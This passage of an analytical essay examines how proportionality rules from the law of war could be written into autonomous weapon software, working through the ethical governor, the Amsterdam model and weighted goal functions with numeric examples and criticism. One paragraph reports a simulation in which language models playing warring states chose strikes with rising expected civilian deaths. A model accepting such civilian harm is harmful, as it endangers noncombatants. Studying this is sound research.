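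To learn a limit from past decisions, engineers would collect each proposed strike's estimated harm and advantage and the commander's decision, then fit a curve to the share approved at each ratio of harm to advantage. If commanders approved nine in ten proposals at 0.02, half at 0.045 and one in ten at 0.08, the software might use 0.045 as its limit. That limit would reflect the army's practice, which depends on more than its view of the law. If a cut-off value of 1 sent some strikes to a distant superior for approval, officers might not propose those they expected to be refused. The record would then contain few such strikes, and the learned limit could reflect the approval policy rather than a legal judgement.

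Using verdicts from later investigations as training data carries a different risk. An investigator who knows how many people died may judge the decision by its result, although the law requires judging it only on the information available beforehand. Broude and Levy (2019) designed an experiment on this bias with laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience, in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*.

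An army could survey its officers instead, but the limit would then depend on the statistical method. The officers' median limit for the headquarters was 50 deaths. Their mean was 11,448, because some of them named enormous numbers. Software trained to minimise its squared errors predicts the mean, while software trained to minimise their absolute size predicts the median. For this target, squaring the errors would allow more than 200 times as many deaths. An engineer might make that choice without knowing it had legal significance.

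A language model may have a tolerance for civilian harm that nobody chose. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or LLaMA 3.1, all since superseded, played every country involved. Each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station, had an assigned number of expected civilian deaths. LLaMA's strikes averaged 28.4 expected deaths and Gemini's averaged 17.6. Across the models, the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models picked actions from a fixed list and weren't asked to apply a coefficient, so these figures are only a rough sign of what they would accept. They do suggest that an army would have to test such a model deep into a campaign as well as on the first day.

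A band allows for disagreement about the cases in the middle. The machine may approve strikes below the lower edge, must refuse strikes above the upper edge, and has to ask a person about the rest. A band fits the evidence better than a single line. In a closing comment to the Hebrew report, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman write that experts' answers converge only in extreme cases, where the harm is very small or very large compared with the military value. The designer still has to choose two numbers. With the headquarters at 1,000 points, the middle half of the officers' answers would give a band from 0.03 to 0.2. But a quarter of the officers would set their limit at 0.03 or lower, so some would object to strikes just below the band. A lower edge that nearly everyone accepted would have to be well under 0.03.

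A wide band also leaves fewer strikes for the machine to decide. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman think the expected harm in most attacks lies between the extremes, so the machine would refer most strikes to a person. If nobody can decide in time, the machine has to hold fire, and the band has the same effect as a single ratio set at its lower edge.

The software can also affect the person's judgement. Some participants in the experiment on the headquarters and the air base first read that the attack might kill 30 civilians. That number affected the limits that the academics and the public set, but Statman and colleagues found no such effect among officers. A screen that displays a suggested limit might influence the lawyer advising the commander more than the commander.

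### Whether numbers clarify the law or replace it

Vestner argues that using AI in targeting will make the law more objective. The treaty's vague terms leave commanders considerable freedom, but software needs exact parameters, so a state that uses it must specify how it applies each term. It might decide, for example, that "doubt" about a target means less than 80 per cent certainty. An army will probably find it simpler to use the same definitions when people decide without AI. Allies who fight together will compare their definitions, and common standards may follow. Vestner sees an early model by Zurek and colleagues, which attaches weights to harm and advantage, as a clear example of specifying "excessive" in this way.

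Vestner notes that the 2016 meeting of experts in Quebec did little to clarify when harm is excessive, but a state that had to set a value for the coefficient p would have to decide. A commander's own sense of what is excessive can change from day to day without anyone noticing, whereas someone has to change a written coefficient, and a superior or a court can ask who did and why.

But a rule that gives the same answer every time can still give the wrong one. An army that sets p at 0.03 and an army that sets it at 0.2 will both be consistent, but they will disagree about option A. Additional Protocol I doesn't specify which value is correct. Even agreement between them wouldn't settle it, since experts can agree on a mistake, as Statman and colleagues point out. On this view, the machine is applying a new rule, such as "no more than one death for every 20 points", rather than a more precise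 version of the proportionality rule, and no state has accepted the new rule as law. Human Rights Watch and others go further and argue that nobody can quantify the targeting rules, so people must always make the decision.

Vestner concedes part of this. He expects the move to calculation to transform the "nature and meaning" of the legal concepts even if their wording stays the same. He also says the numbers could become a separate law for computers, but thinks they are more likely to spread to human decisions.

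States can change the shared understanding of a treaty through their practice. A coefficient could gain legal force this way only if other states knew about it and accepted it, and armies tend to keep such figures secret. Vestner adds that states may prefer not to agree on numbers, because vague law leaves them more freedom to act. For the foreseeable future, then, p will be one army's instruction to its own machines. As with a cut-off value, a strike that passes the test may still be unlawful.

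An army can reduce that risk by setting p lower than it thinks the law requires, so that reasonable commanders would seldom find excessive harm in a strike that passes the test. At a p of 0.01, option B fails along with A, and the aircraft can attack only the lesser objective or hold fire. The army would give up many attacks that the law allows. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman warn that such restraint has moral drawbacks too, for instance when it leaves civilians exposed to enemy attacks. They suggest that states might refrain in doubtful cases only when a war doesn't threaten their existence, and otherwise act on their best understanding of the rule. An army that followed this advice might set a lower p for an intervention abroad than for the defence of its own cities, although the treaty sets the same test for both.

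## Writing the rule as a limit on action

Once an army has chosen a value for p, a programmer can apply it by writing the proportionality rule as a constraint. Other software then has to propose attacks, predict their results, apply the remaining legal duties and choose among the attacks that pass. Researchers have published two designs detailed enough to work through with numbers: the ethical governor, which ran in a simulator, and the Amsterdam model, which exists mainly on paper.

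### The ethical governor

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, described the ethical governor, software that checks each action proposed by a robot's other software before any command reaches the weapons. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe bounds. If a proposed action is a forbidden attack, the ethical governor blocks it, sends the planning software the rule the attack would have broken, and alerts the operator.

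Each rule is a database record containing a condition in formal logic that the software can test, a description for people to read, the rule's source, and an on/off switch. Some rules are prohibitions, which block an attack when their condition is true, and others are obligations, which call for one. The prohibitions from the law of war are in long-term memory, and changing them takes "two-key permission". The rules of engagement, which are the orders on using force in a particular mission, are in short-term memory. The designers also meant the switch for operator overrides, so the prohibitions are reliable only if use of the switch is well controlled.

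The governor works only while the robot has authority to use lethal force and somebody has accepted responsibility for it. The sensors give each possible target a label, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty, which must exceed a threshold set before the mission. The governor then tests the prohibitions, and any one that applies stops the attack. If none applies, it tests the obligations, at least one of which must apply for the attack to go ahead. The robot therefore fires only when the rules of engagement require it, even if the law would allow the attack, and otherwise carries on with its mission.

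Arkin and his colleagues tested a prototype governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. They programmed the aircraft to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where the aircraft had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because one of its rules prohibited attacking any identified target near a cultural landmark, and the cemetery counted as one.

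That rule is stricter than the law. The law bans attacks on cultural property, but it doesn't make every nearby soldier immune. An attacker would normally have to judge how much damage a strike on the soldiers would do. A ban on all attacks within a certain distance replaces this judgement with a measurement, but it rules out some lawful attacks. An enemy who learned the distance could also shelter inside it.

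The scenario tested the governor's logic but not its perception, since the simulator supplied the facts that the target was an enemy group and that a cemetery was nearby. The designers acknowledged that they were assuming accurate identification would become possible.

### The governor's proportionality routine

An attack that satisfies the prohibitions and obligations goes to a routine that chooses the weapon and the point of release. The designers wanted the routine to follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to try to reduce the civilian harm they foresee, not just to avoid intending it.

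The routine starts with the most effective weapon against the target. It goes through the positions from which that weapon would destroy the target, discards any that would break a prohibition, and calculates the "carnage" for the others. It then selects the position with the least carnage. If that amount is acceptable, the routine returns the weapon and the position. If it isn't, the routine repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapons are left, the governor blocks the attack.

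Carnage is broader than incidental harm. It covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, friendly troops and enemy fighters, while the proportionality rule doesn't count casualties among enemy fighters as harm. The designers didn't say how to add these together. If every death counted equally, a position that kills ten enemy fighters and no civilians would rank worse than one that kills two enemy fighters and three civilians. They avoided this problem in their demonstration by comparing positions on expected civilian casualties.

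The judgement that lawyers argue about is in one line of the routine, which rejects a weapon if the carnage is "too high given military necessity of target". The routine doesn't define "too high". For the prototype, the designers filled the gap with a table of values that they called purely hypothetical:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
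| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Somebody still has to decide how many deaths separate "low" from "medium" in the table. At level 5 the table allows even "high" collateral damage, its highest category, so no number of deaths would be excessive. The level also depends on the target and not on the weapon, so the table allows a strike with a 20 per cent chance of success to cause as much harm as one with a 90 per cent chance against the same target, although its anticipated advantage is less than a quarter as large.

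A later model, *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations with Cellular Automation*, uses tables with separate entries for civilian deaths, injuries, damaged objects and military advantage, and labels each combination proportional or disproportionate. This avoids adding different harms together, but even four levels for each entry produce 256 combinations to label. The result also depends on which harms are counted. In simulations for *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, counting psychological as well as physical harm lowered the share of assessments that found an action proportional by 7 percentage points.

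The governor used the routine in its second scenario, in which an enemy convoy was close to a hospital on one side, a crowded apartment building on another and a parked taxi on a third. The aircraft carried two 500-pound bombs and four Hellfire missiles. The governor searched for a place to release a bomb and rejected positions that would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It found one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

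In the designers' invented weapon data, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a Hellfire had a 20 per cent chance and could hurt them only within 20 feet. The routine stops at the first acceptable weapon, so it never tested a missile, which might have spared the taxi. An attacker might well be entitled to reject a weapon that usually fails, but the duty to take feasible precautions still requires the attacker to consider it.

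The four-option example shows the same fault more clearly. Suppose the limit for the objective that A and B both attack is 5 deaths. The routine starts with the larger munition, finds that its best release position would kill 4 people on average, and returns option A. It never tries the smaller munition, which would kill 1. If the limit were 3 deaths, the routine would reject A and go on to B. The routine finds the least harmful release position for each weapon it tries but does not compare weapons, so it avoids the three extra deaths only if the limit is below 4.

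A programmer could make the routine test every weapon before choosing, but it would then need a rule for the choice. "Least carnage" is a poor rule because it would nearly always select the machine gun in the designers' data, which has a 2 per cent chance of destroying the convoy. Somebody has to decide how much effectiveness the attacker must give up to spare a given number of people.

The routine also works on one target at a time, so it can't apply Article 57(3), which governs the choice between targets.

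### The targeting cycle

The Amsterdam model, named here after the university where its designers worked, does compare targets. The same three researchers published it in 2022 (Kwik and colleagues) and revised it in 2023 (Zurek and colleagues). The Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022) announced Zurek's earlier work on a way of weighing harm against advantage for software that advises commanders.

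The researchers built the model around the targeting cycle, the sequence of steps by which armed forces set goals, choose targets and weapons, attack and assess the result. They drew on American and NATO procedures and worked out where each legal duty comes in:

| Step | What the staff do | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal analysis | Study what higher command wants to achieve | None yet |
| 2. Target analysis | Identify possible targets | Verify that they are military; among targets of similar advantage, prefer the least harmful |
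| 3. Capability analysis | Compare weapons and ways to deliver them | Reject excessive harm; minimise harm; reject illegal weapons |
| 4. Capability assignment | Match weapons to targets and pass on the order | Repeat the checks in more detail; warn civilians where possible |
| 5. Execution | Carry out the attack | Keep checking until nobody can recall the weapon |
| 6. Assessment | Examine the results | Record them, and deal with any violations |

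No separate legal test applies to the goals from the first step, but those goals affect how much every target is worth in the later steps.

A machine doesn't have to follow the steps in this order. In the 2023 version, one part of the software lists the available attacks, removes those aimed at civilians or other unlawful targets, predicts the possible results of the remaining attacks and how likely each result is, and scores each result for military advantage and civilian harm. The other part applies the legal tests to these scores and can run all the tests at the same time. Each test is a separate module, so a commander could judge proportionality personally and leave only the search for the least harmful method to a drone.

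Zurek and colleagues want the legal tests to be explicit formulas, unlike the learned scoring, because the assessment step requires someone to explain why the machine attacked. An investigator could see, for example, that the software compared 1 expected death with a limit of 4 and approved the strike.

The designers take the removal of unlawful targets for granted more than any other step. They assume the software can do it, and add that telling a military aircraft from a civilian one will be much easier than recognising when a civilian has joined the fighting.

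Repeating the checks also needs more care than the table suggests. Both the ethical governor and the Amsterdam model reassess an attack as new information arrives, so that they can call it off. But a machine that fires as soon as an attack passes will tend to act on the estimate most favourable to attacking. If sensor errors give an unlawful attack an independent 1 per cent chance of passing each check, the chance that it passes at least once in 100 checks is about 63 per cent. A designer could require several passes in a row, or bar the machine from reconsidering a rejected attack until something on the ground has changed.

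### The legal tests as formulas

Kwik and colleagues wrote the proportionality test as a ratio:

incidental harm ÷ military advantage ≤ p

With p at 0.05, options A, B and C all pass. Option D, holding fire, has no ratio because 0 ÷ 0 is undefined. A programmer can avoid the division by writing the test as harm ≤ p × advantage, which D passes.

In the 2023 version, Zurek and colleagues replaced harm with civilian welfare, a value that is inversely proportional to harm. The published formula is:

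military advantage ≤ p × civilian welfare

This is not the proportionality rule. If civilian welfare is 1 divided by expected deaths and p is 100, Option B, with 1 expected death, has a welfare of 1 and a right-hand side of 100. B passes because its advantage of 80 points is less than 100. If its objective becomes more important and the advantage rises to 120 points, B fails, although it would kill no more people than before. A strike expected to kill 50 people for 1 point of advantage passes, because its welfare is 0.02, which makes the right-hand side 2.

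Turning the inequality round wouldn't help. Option C, with 0.1 expected deaths, has a welfare of 10, so it would need 1,000 points of advantage to pass and would fail for being too safe. To match the 2022 ratio, the software has to multiply the two values:

military advantage × civilian welfare ≥ 1 ÷ p

With p at 0.05 again, the product must be at least 20. A scores 25, B scores 80 and C scores 200, so all three pass, as they did under the ratio. The strike that kills 50 people scores 0.02 and fails. Zurek and colleagues describe the rule correctly in words and multiply advantage by welfare in another formula, so the published test is probably a slip, but software that copied it would still run without an error message.

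The civilian welfare score causes a further problem when the result of an attack is uncertain. The 2023 design scores each possible result and then averages the scores. Suppose a strike is equally likely to kill one person or nine, so the expected number of deaths is five. The welfare scores are 1 and 0.11, and their average is 0.56, the same as for a strike certain to kill 1.8 people. Taking the inverse before averaging always makes an uncertain strike look less harmful than it is. If one possible result is that nobody dies, its score is 1 ÷ 0, which is undefined, so the average can't be calculated. The simplest remedy is to average the deaths before taking the inverse, or to drop the civilian welfare score. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) returned to how to combine uncertainty with the scoring.

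Both versions also contain a formula for Article 57(3). For any two targets, the 2022 version selects the first if the advantages are similar and the first causes less harm, and otherwise selects the second. When the advantages differ widely, Article 57(3) doesn't require choosing either target, but the formula always selects the second, so it selects C if the software compares A with C, and A if the order is reversed.

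The 2023 version avoids this by passing an option unless another option has the same advantage and causes less harm. But the treaty's word is "similar", which is broader than "same". If C were worth 75 points, B would still pass, because 75 is not equal to 80. Scores averaged from many predictions will almost never be exactly equal, so the test would hardly ever reject an option.

A tolerance of, say, 10 points would bring back "similar", but comparing targets in pairs can still leave one that is outside the tolerance. Suppose three targets are worth 80, 72 and 64 points, with 3, 2 and 1 expected deaths. The 72-point target eliminates the 80-point one, and the 64-point target eliminates the 72-point one. Only the 64-point target is left, although it is 16 points below the best. To prevent this, the software could measure similarity from the most valuable lawful target. It would then keep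 the targets worth 80 and 72 points and select the one worth 72, which has fewer expected deaths.

The minimisation test picks the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. The ratio allows for the attacker's military needs, since the duty covers only feasible precautions, but it can also favour trivial attacks. An attack that kills nobody has a ratio of zero whether it gains 1 point of advantage or 100, so it ranks ahead of every attack that carries any risk.

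Zurek and colleagues support some of their tests by citing the experiment in *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* An experiment of this kind can show that software applies a formula as intended, but not that the advantage scores are right. Checking the tests one at a time also wouldn't reveal faults that appear only when they run together.

### When the tests run together

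In the 2023 version, an attack must pass every test. The software ranks the passing attacks from highest to lowest military advantage. If none passes, the designers conclude that no attack can both achieve the commander's goals and comply with IHL.

Suppose the software uses the corrected proportionality test, with p at 0.05. A, B and C all pass it. The minimisation test then keeps only C, which has the lowest ratio, so the ranking has no effect and the aircraft attacks the lesser objective. An aircraft that could always find a minor target in an empty field would never attack anything more important.

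The designers included the commander's minimum scores to exclude attacks that achieve too little to be worthwhile. Suppose the minimum is 50 points of advantage, which only A and B meet. The minimisation test has already rejected A and B in favour of C, so no option passes both tests and the aircraft holds fire. Yet option B would gain 80 points for 1 expected death, well within the limit, and it is the less harmful way to attack its objective.

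The minimisation test is at fault because it compares B with an option that the aircraft isn't going to use. Similarly, if a banned munition had the lowest ratio, the minimisation test would reject every other option, the treaty test would reject the banned munition, and again nothing would remain.

The remedy is to apply the other tests first and look for the least harmful option only among those that are left. With a minimum of 50 points, the software compares A with B and chooses B. But the commander's minimum now decides how much work the duty to minimise can do:

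| Commander's minimum advantage | Options compared | Option chosen | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 points | A, B, C | C | 0.1 |
| Above 20, up to 80 | A, B | B | 1 |
| Above 80, up to 100 | A | A | 4 |
| Above 100 | None | D (hold fire) | 0 |

A minimum of 90 points leaves only A, which passes the minimisation test automatically because the software has nothing to compare it with. The minimum may be justified. If the objective is a bridge and any weaker strike would leave it open to tanks, the smaller munition isn't a real alternative. But if the commander just prefers a more thorough result, the law may well require B, and the software can't distinguish these cases from the number 90 alone. The model also allows a minimum for civilian welfare, which works as a ceiling on harm. A ceiling of 2 expected deaths would rule out A, and since the 90-point minimum already excludes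 B, the aircraft would hold fire.

The trouble arises partly because the Amsterdam formula applies the duty to minimise to every combination of target and weapon, rather than only to different ways of attacking one target. C therefore eliminates B, even though the law doesn't require an attacker to give up an 80-point objective for a 20-point one.

A designer could instead run the minimisation test separately for each objective. B would beat A, and C would have no competitor. Since 80 and 20 points aren't similar, both B and C would remain under Article 57(3), and the ranking would put B first without the commander setting any minimum. If the commander required 90 points, the order of the tests would again matter. Software that minimised first would keep B, then reject it for falling short of 90 and hold fire, while software that applied the 90-point minimum first would choose A. The designer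 therefore has to decide whether a commander's goal can override the duty to minimise, or whether somebody must first confirm that B isn't feasible.

Without the minimisation test, a machine seeking the greatest advantage within the ratio limit would pick A when p is 0.05, because A offers the most advantage, at 100 points, and its ratio of 0.04 is within the limit. The machine would kill three more people on average than if it picked B, without checking whether B was feasible. The ethical governor reached the same option by stopping at the first acceptable weapon.

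A's ratio looks acceptable because it is an average over all 100 points. B achieves the first 80 with one death. The other 20 add three deaths, or 0.15 per point, which is three times the limit. A designer could therefore set a separate limit on the added deaths per added point when moving from one weapon to a more harmful one. If this limit were also 0.05, the extra 20 points could justify one more death but not three, and the machine would have to choose B. The treaty doesn't require the two limits to be equal. An army would have to defend the new limit as a judgment of what is feasible, and separately defend p as a judgment of what is excessive.

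Even correct tests can compare only the attacks on their list. Both designs vary the weapon, and the governor also searches for the best release position. But if the workshop beside a depot is empty at midnight, the least harmful attack may be to drop the same bomb then instead of at noon. Unless the software that draws up the list includes waiting, the tests can approve the noon attack as the least harmful one available.

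## Writing the rule as a weighted goal

The ethical governor and the Amsterdam model both test attacks against limits. In the journal *Militaire Spectator*, Elands, Huizing and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, proposed instead that a military machine should look for the highest score. Their goal function multiplies each goal by a weight and adds the results, much as the self-driving car's formula combined minutes with the risk of an accident. The legislature writes an ethical goal function, which expresses society's legal and moral values, including the law of war. The commander writes a mission goal function that must comply with it. The machine estimates the current situation, predicts the results of each available course of action, and chooses the one with the highest total.

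The machine is supposed to decide as qualified people would in the same situation if they had enough time and information. This resembles the reasonable commander standard and shares its weakness in close cases.

### Reasons for using weights

Elands and colleagues grant that people can read rules easily and can usually tell when a machine has broken one. But nobody can write a rule for every situation, and when two rules conflict, somebody has to compare the consequences anyway. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), a group that included Leon Kester of TNO, make a similar argument about traffic in *Ethics of automated vehicles*. A car may sometimes be safer if it exceeds the speed limit or mounts the pavement, so they want governments to write goal functions that determine when it may do so.

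The argument is weaker for the law of war. Rules that only forbid attacks cannot conflict with one another, because holding fire obeys them all. A conflict arises only when something else, such as an order to protect a convoy, requires an attack. The proportionality rule also has no gaps, since it applies to every attack that puts civilians at risk. A government can let cars break a traffic rule for safety, but it cannot let a weapon break the proportionality rule to get a better total.

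The TNO researchers also complain that commanders translate a mission's goals into effects and actions but seldom quantify the connection. Armies then often measure their effort, such as sorties flown or munitions dropped, instead of what it achieved. People lower down also have to interpret orders from the political level, sometimes with little time. A goal function would force staff to specify beforehand how much each action contributes, and would let outsiders inspect the values behind it. It would also be separate from the software that works out how to reach the goals, so a government could change the weights without rebuilding the machine.

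These benefits hold if the numbers measure something real. Staff who can only rank three targets would have to invent the differences between their scores. Elands and colleagues acknowledge that their claims "remain to be validated through scientific research".

### What the weight does

With only advantage and deaths in the goal function, the formula is:

score = anticipated advantage − w × expected deaths

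| w | A | B | C | D (hold fire) | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 75 | 19.5 | 0 | A |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 18 | 0 | B |
| 100 | −300 | −20 | 10 | 0 | C |
| 300 | −1,100 | −220 | −10 | 0 | D |

The machine picks A if w is below 6.7, B from 6.7 to 66.7, and C from 66.7 to 200. Above 200 it holds fire. A and B tie at 6.7 because A gains 20 more points than B but kills three more people, and 20 ÷ 3 is about 6.7.

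The weight w is the number of points of military advantage that count as much as one death. At a w of 20, the machine accepts one more death whenever it gains more than 20 points. Some people object to formulas like this because they think putting a number on human life gives it a monetary value. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) replies that such functions don't have to value life in material terms. This formula doesn't involve money, but it still sets a fixed rate for trading deaths against military gain, which many critics object to.

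The sum has an advantage over the Amsterdam model's minimisation test, which rejected every attack except the trivial option C. The sum selects B over a wide range of weights, and the commander doesn't have to set a minimum. Two lawmakers who set w at 7 and 65 would differ ninefold on how much weight to give a life, but the sum would select B for both.

But w sets both the limit on harm and how much advantage the machine gives up to spare lives when several attacks are within that limit. An attack scores better than holding fire only if its ratio of deaths to advantage is below 1 ÷ w, so a w of 20 corresponds to a proportionality coefficient p of 0.05. An army might want the machine to give up as much as 100 points of advantage to avoid a death when it has a choice of lawful attacks. Setting w at 100, though, also lowers the limit to one death per 100 points, which rules out B altogether.

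### Who sets the weights and who answers for them

Elands and colleagues divide the work among five parties:

| Who | Task |
|---|---|
| Legislature | Sets the ethical and legal goals, preferably for all operations |
| Government and military authorities | Set the strategic goals and rules of engagement for one mission |
| Commander | Writes the mission goal function within those limits |
| Manufacturer | Tests before deployment that the machine works properly |
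| Courts | Decide who is accountable if the machine does something unlawful |

This division is meant to move moral decisions from commanders in the heat of battle to people with the authority to make them. It works only if commanders can't change how much a life counts against military advantage, but they can, because they set the advantage scores. Suppose the legislature sets w at 10. A then scores 60 and B scores 70, so the machine uses the smaller munition. A commander who considers the mission vital doubles every advantage score. A now scores 160 and B scores 150, so the machine uses the larger munition and kills three more people on average. The legislature's weight is still 10, but each life now counts half as much relative to military advantage.

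Elands and colleagues require the mission goal function to comply with the ethical one but give no formula for checking this. To keep control of the trade-off between military advantage and civilian harm, the legislature would also have to fix the scale for measuring advantage, for example by assigning points to a few reference results, such as disabling an enemy headquarters for a day. But the value of such a result depends on the operation, which lawmakers can't know in advance.

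Responsibility is also unclear when the legislature makes the mistake. Suppose the machine works as designed and the commander complies with the ethical goal function, but an attack causes excessive harm because w is too low. The courts are supposed to enforce the ethical goal function, but that doesn't help if the function itself is wrong. The state would have violated international law, and the commander would still have been bound by the proportionality rule. It is harder to see how a court could hold the lawmakers to account.

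If no ethical goal function exists when a mission begins, the commander may have to write the legal and ethical terms too, under time pressure, and the legislature can evaluate them later. No legislature is known to have set such weights for weapons, so for now this exception would be the normal case, and commanders would have to do the work that the proposal was supposed to take from them.

The machine would explain its chosen plan before carrying it out, and the commander could reject it or abort the mission later. But anyone who overrode a plan derived from its goal functions would be accountable for disregarding the limits set by the legislature or the military authorities, and might have to justify the decision to judicial authorities. A commander who cancelled a strike because a bus seemed to be approaching would risk an inquiry, while one who let it go ahead could cite the goal function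 as justification.

This is the wrong incentive, given the legal duty to call off an attack once its harm looks excessive. It would be better to require a justification mainly from commanders who order an attack that the machine has rejected. Cancelling a strike can also lead to deaths, for instance among troops waiting for support, so an army may want to review those decisions. But reviewers shouldn't start by assuming that the machine was right.

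### Where the weights could come from

The middle half of the surveyed officers' answers about the enemy headquarters implied a p between 0.03 and 0.2, which corresponds to a w between 5 and 33. The machine would choose A if w were 5 and B if w were 33.

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, describe a way to combine such different views:

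total score = sum, over all people and all factors, of (the person's weight for the factor × the person's score for it)

Each person's weights add up to 1, so everyone has the same total to distribute, as in a vote. People must agree on the factors, the method of adding up and a way to check the results, but not on the weights. A panel of experts, for example from the legislature, could stand in for the whole society.

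The method's result depends on the unit used to measure advantage. Suppose three lawmakers would give up 5, 20 and 100 points of advantage to avoid one death, and all of them score advantage and deaths in simple proportion to their size. Each person's weights must add up to 1, so the first lawmaker puts 1/6 on a point and 5/6 on a death, the second puts 1/21 and 20/21, and the third puts 1/101 and 100/101. These weights sum to 0.224 for a point and 2.776 for a death, so the group would give up 12.4 points to avoid one death. If staff had recorded advantage in units of 100 points, the same three opinions would have produced a figure of about 31 points. A strike that gains 20 points and kills one person on average would pass under the first figure and fail under the second, so an engineer who picked the unit for convenience would have decided whether to allow it.

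Researchers have begun to measure weights for automated cars. For *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues asked 89 people at a Dutch university, most of them students, to choose between manoeuvres in traffic dilemmas. The manoeuvres differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's age and responsibility for the danger, the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm. The researchers fitted a model's weights to the choices, and it correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agreement among participants was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

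The fitted weights also imply trades that the participants might reject. In the model for serious accidents, before the researchers removed overlapping terms, causing a death instead of a severe injury lowers a manoeuvre's score by 1.15, while a minor offence, such as briefly entering a bus lane, lowers it by 1.71. All else equal, a car using these weights would kill someone rather than enter the bus lane and injure them severely. Yet every participant said that a car should always consider physical harm, while only 13 per cent said this about legality. The estimates are imprecise, and the experiment was meant to test the method, not to produce weights for real cars. But a legislature that adopted fitted weights without checking such cases could enact a preference that hardly anybody holds.

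Measured preferences can also include factors that lawmakers might want to leave out. The proportionality rule doesn't rank civilians by age, but the participants gave more weight to younger victims. Many of them still found this ethically problematic.

*Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026) continued this work on cars. The closest military study is *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024). In it, 1,980 Australians were asked to improve the designs of a mine-clearing submarine and a drone that drops bombs, with a budget for at most about a quarter of the available features. For the drone, the options included human help with decisions, geographical limits and video recordings of the bombings. Participants' choices varied widely, even among the third who opposed autonomous military systems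 when asked directly. The study shows that ordinary people can make trade-offs about weapons, but participants weren't asked how many deaths a military gain could justify, so the results don't give a value for w.

### Revising the weights

Elands and colleagues want the legislature to keep updating the ethical goal function as society and technology change. Aliman and Kester compare these updates to regular elections. Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, a group that included Elands and Kester, developed the idea into a "socio-technical feedback loop", which consists of four connected loops:

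- **Governance:** laws, policies and principles set the terms for military AI.
- **Design:** designers and others with a stake turn those terms into requirements for the machine and the people working with it.
- **Development:** engineers build and test the system, while the organisation trains its users.
- **Operation:** users configure the system for a mission, watch how it behaves and report problems.

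Each slower loop governs the faster ones and changes in response to their results. Heijnen and colleagues illustrate this with rapid-fire guns that protect the gate of an urban base from car bombs. Once a guard gives the order, the guns can fire automatically within a marked zone, where they might hit passers-by. A review before deployment leads to requirements for the operator's screen and for automatic responses to failures. Incidents at the gate can later lead to changes in training, in the design or even in the ethical guidelines. If the guns used a goal function, the government might raise w in response to repeated injuries to passers-by.

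By then, people would already have been hurt. Heijnen and colleagues list the ethical goal function among the methods that take more than a day to affect behaviour, so revising it can't stop a machine with a bad weight during an attack. Someone on the spot has to do that, which is another reason not to discourage commanders from intervening.

Who takes part in the revision also matters. A legislature answers to its own voters, but the people whose lives are weighted by w often live in another country. Heijnen and colleagues mention that residents of the mission area could be included in the process, but don't give those residents a vote on the weights.

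Lawmakers can raise w above what the law requires, but lowering it doesn't make any more strikes lawful.

### What a sum can buy

A large enough gain can outweigh any number of deaths in a weighted sum, or under a constant ratio of harm to advantage. If w is 20, the machine would carry out an attack that kills 1,000 civilians whenever the advantage is worth more than 20,000 points. But the law also sets limits that hold however large the gain, such as the ban on attacks aimed at civilians, and a weighted sum doesn't include them. Suppose that bombing a crowded market would kill 200 civilians and frighten the enemy into a surrender that the commander values at 10,000 points. The law bans this attack, but it scores 6,000, so the machine would carry it out.

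Other goals in the sum can also outweigh excessive harm. When w is 300, every attack in the example scores less than holding fire. If the commander adds a penalty of 50 points for returning without attacking, holding fire scores −50 and attack C scores −10, so the machine attacks even though the harm is excessive by the legislature's weight.

Adding up results across a sequence of actions, as the TNO proposal does, can give a plan a high score even when it includes an unlawful strike. Suppose w is 20 and the machine must choose between two plans. The first is a harmless strike worth 60 points. The second combines a strike that gains 200 points and kills one person with a strike that gains 10 points and kills five. The second plan scores 180 − 90 = 90, so the machine chooses it, even though one of its strikes kills five people for 10 points.

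Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, attribute some of the problems with goal functions to scoring only outcomes. They repeat an example in which a machine told to make all people happy kills everyone, since nobody is then unhappy. They propose scoring the whole transition, from the starting situation through the action to the result, and Elands and colleagues adopt this approach. It helps with weapons because the law treats an attack on a depot whose blast kills a person differently from an attack that deliberately targets that person, even though the person dies in both. A function that scores actions can include a penalty for targeting civilians.

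However, a large enough gain can still outweigh a penalty. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that goal functions can express rules. A very large penalty comes close to a ban, but it works badly when the machine is uncertain. If attacking a family home subtracts a million points, a 1-in-10,000 chance that the target is a home subtracts 100 points, which cancels the whole advantage of option A. If the penalty is only 10,000 points, the machine would accept a 1 per cent chance of attacking a home for any gain above 100 points, and a greater chance for a more valuable target.

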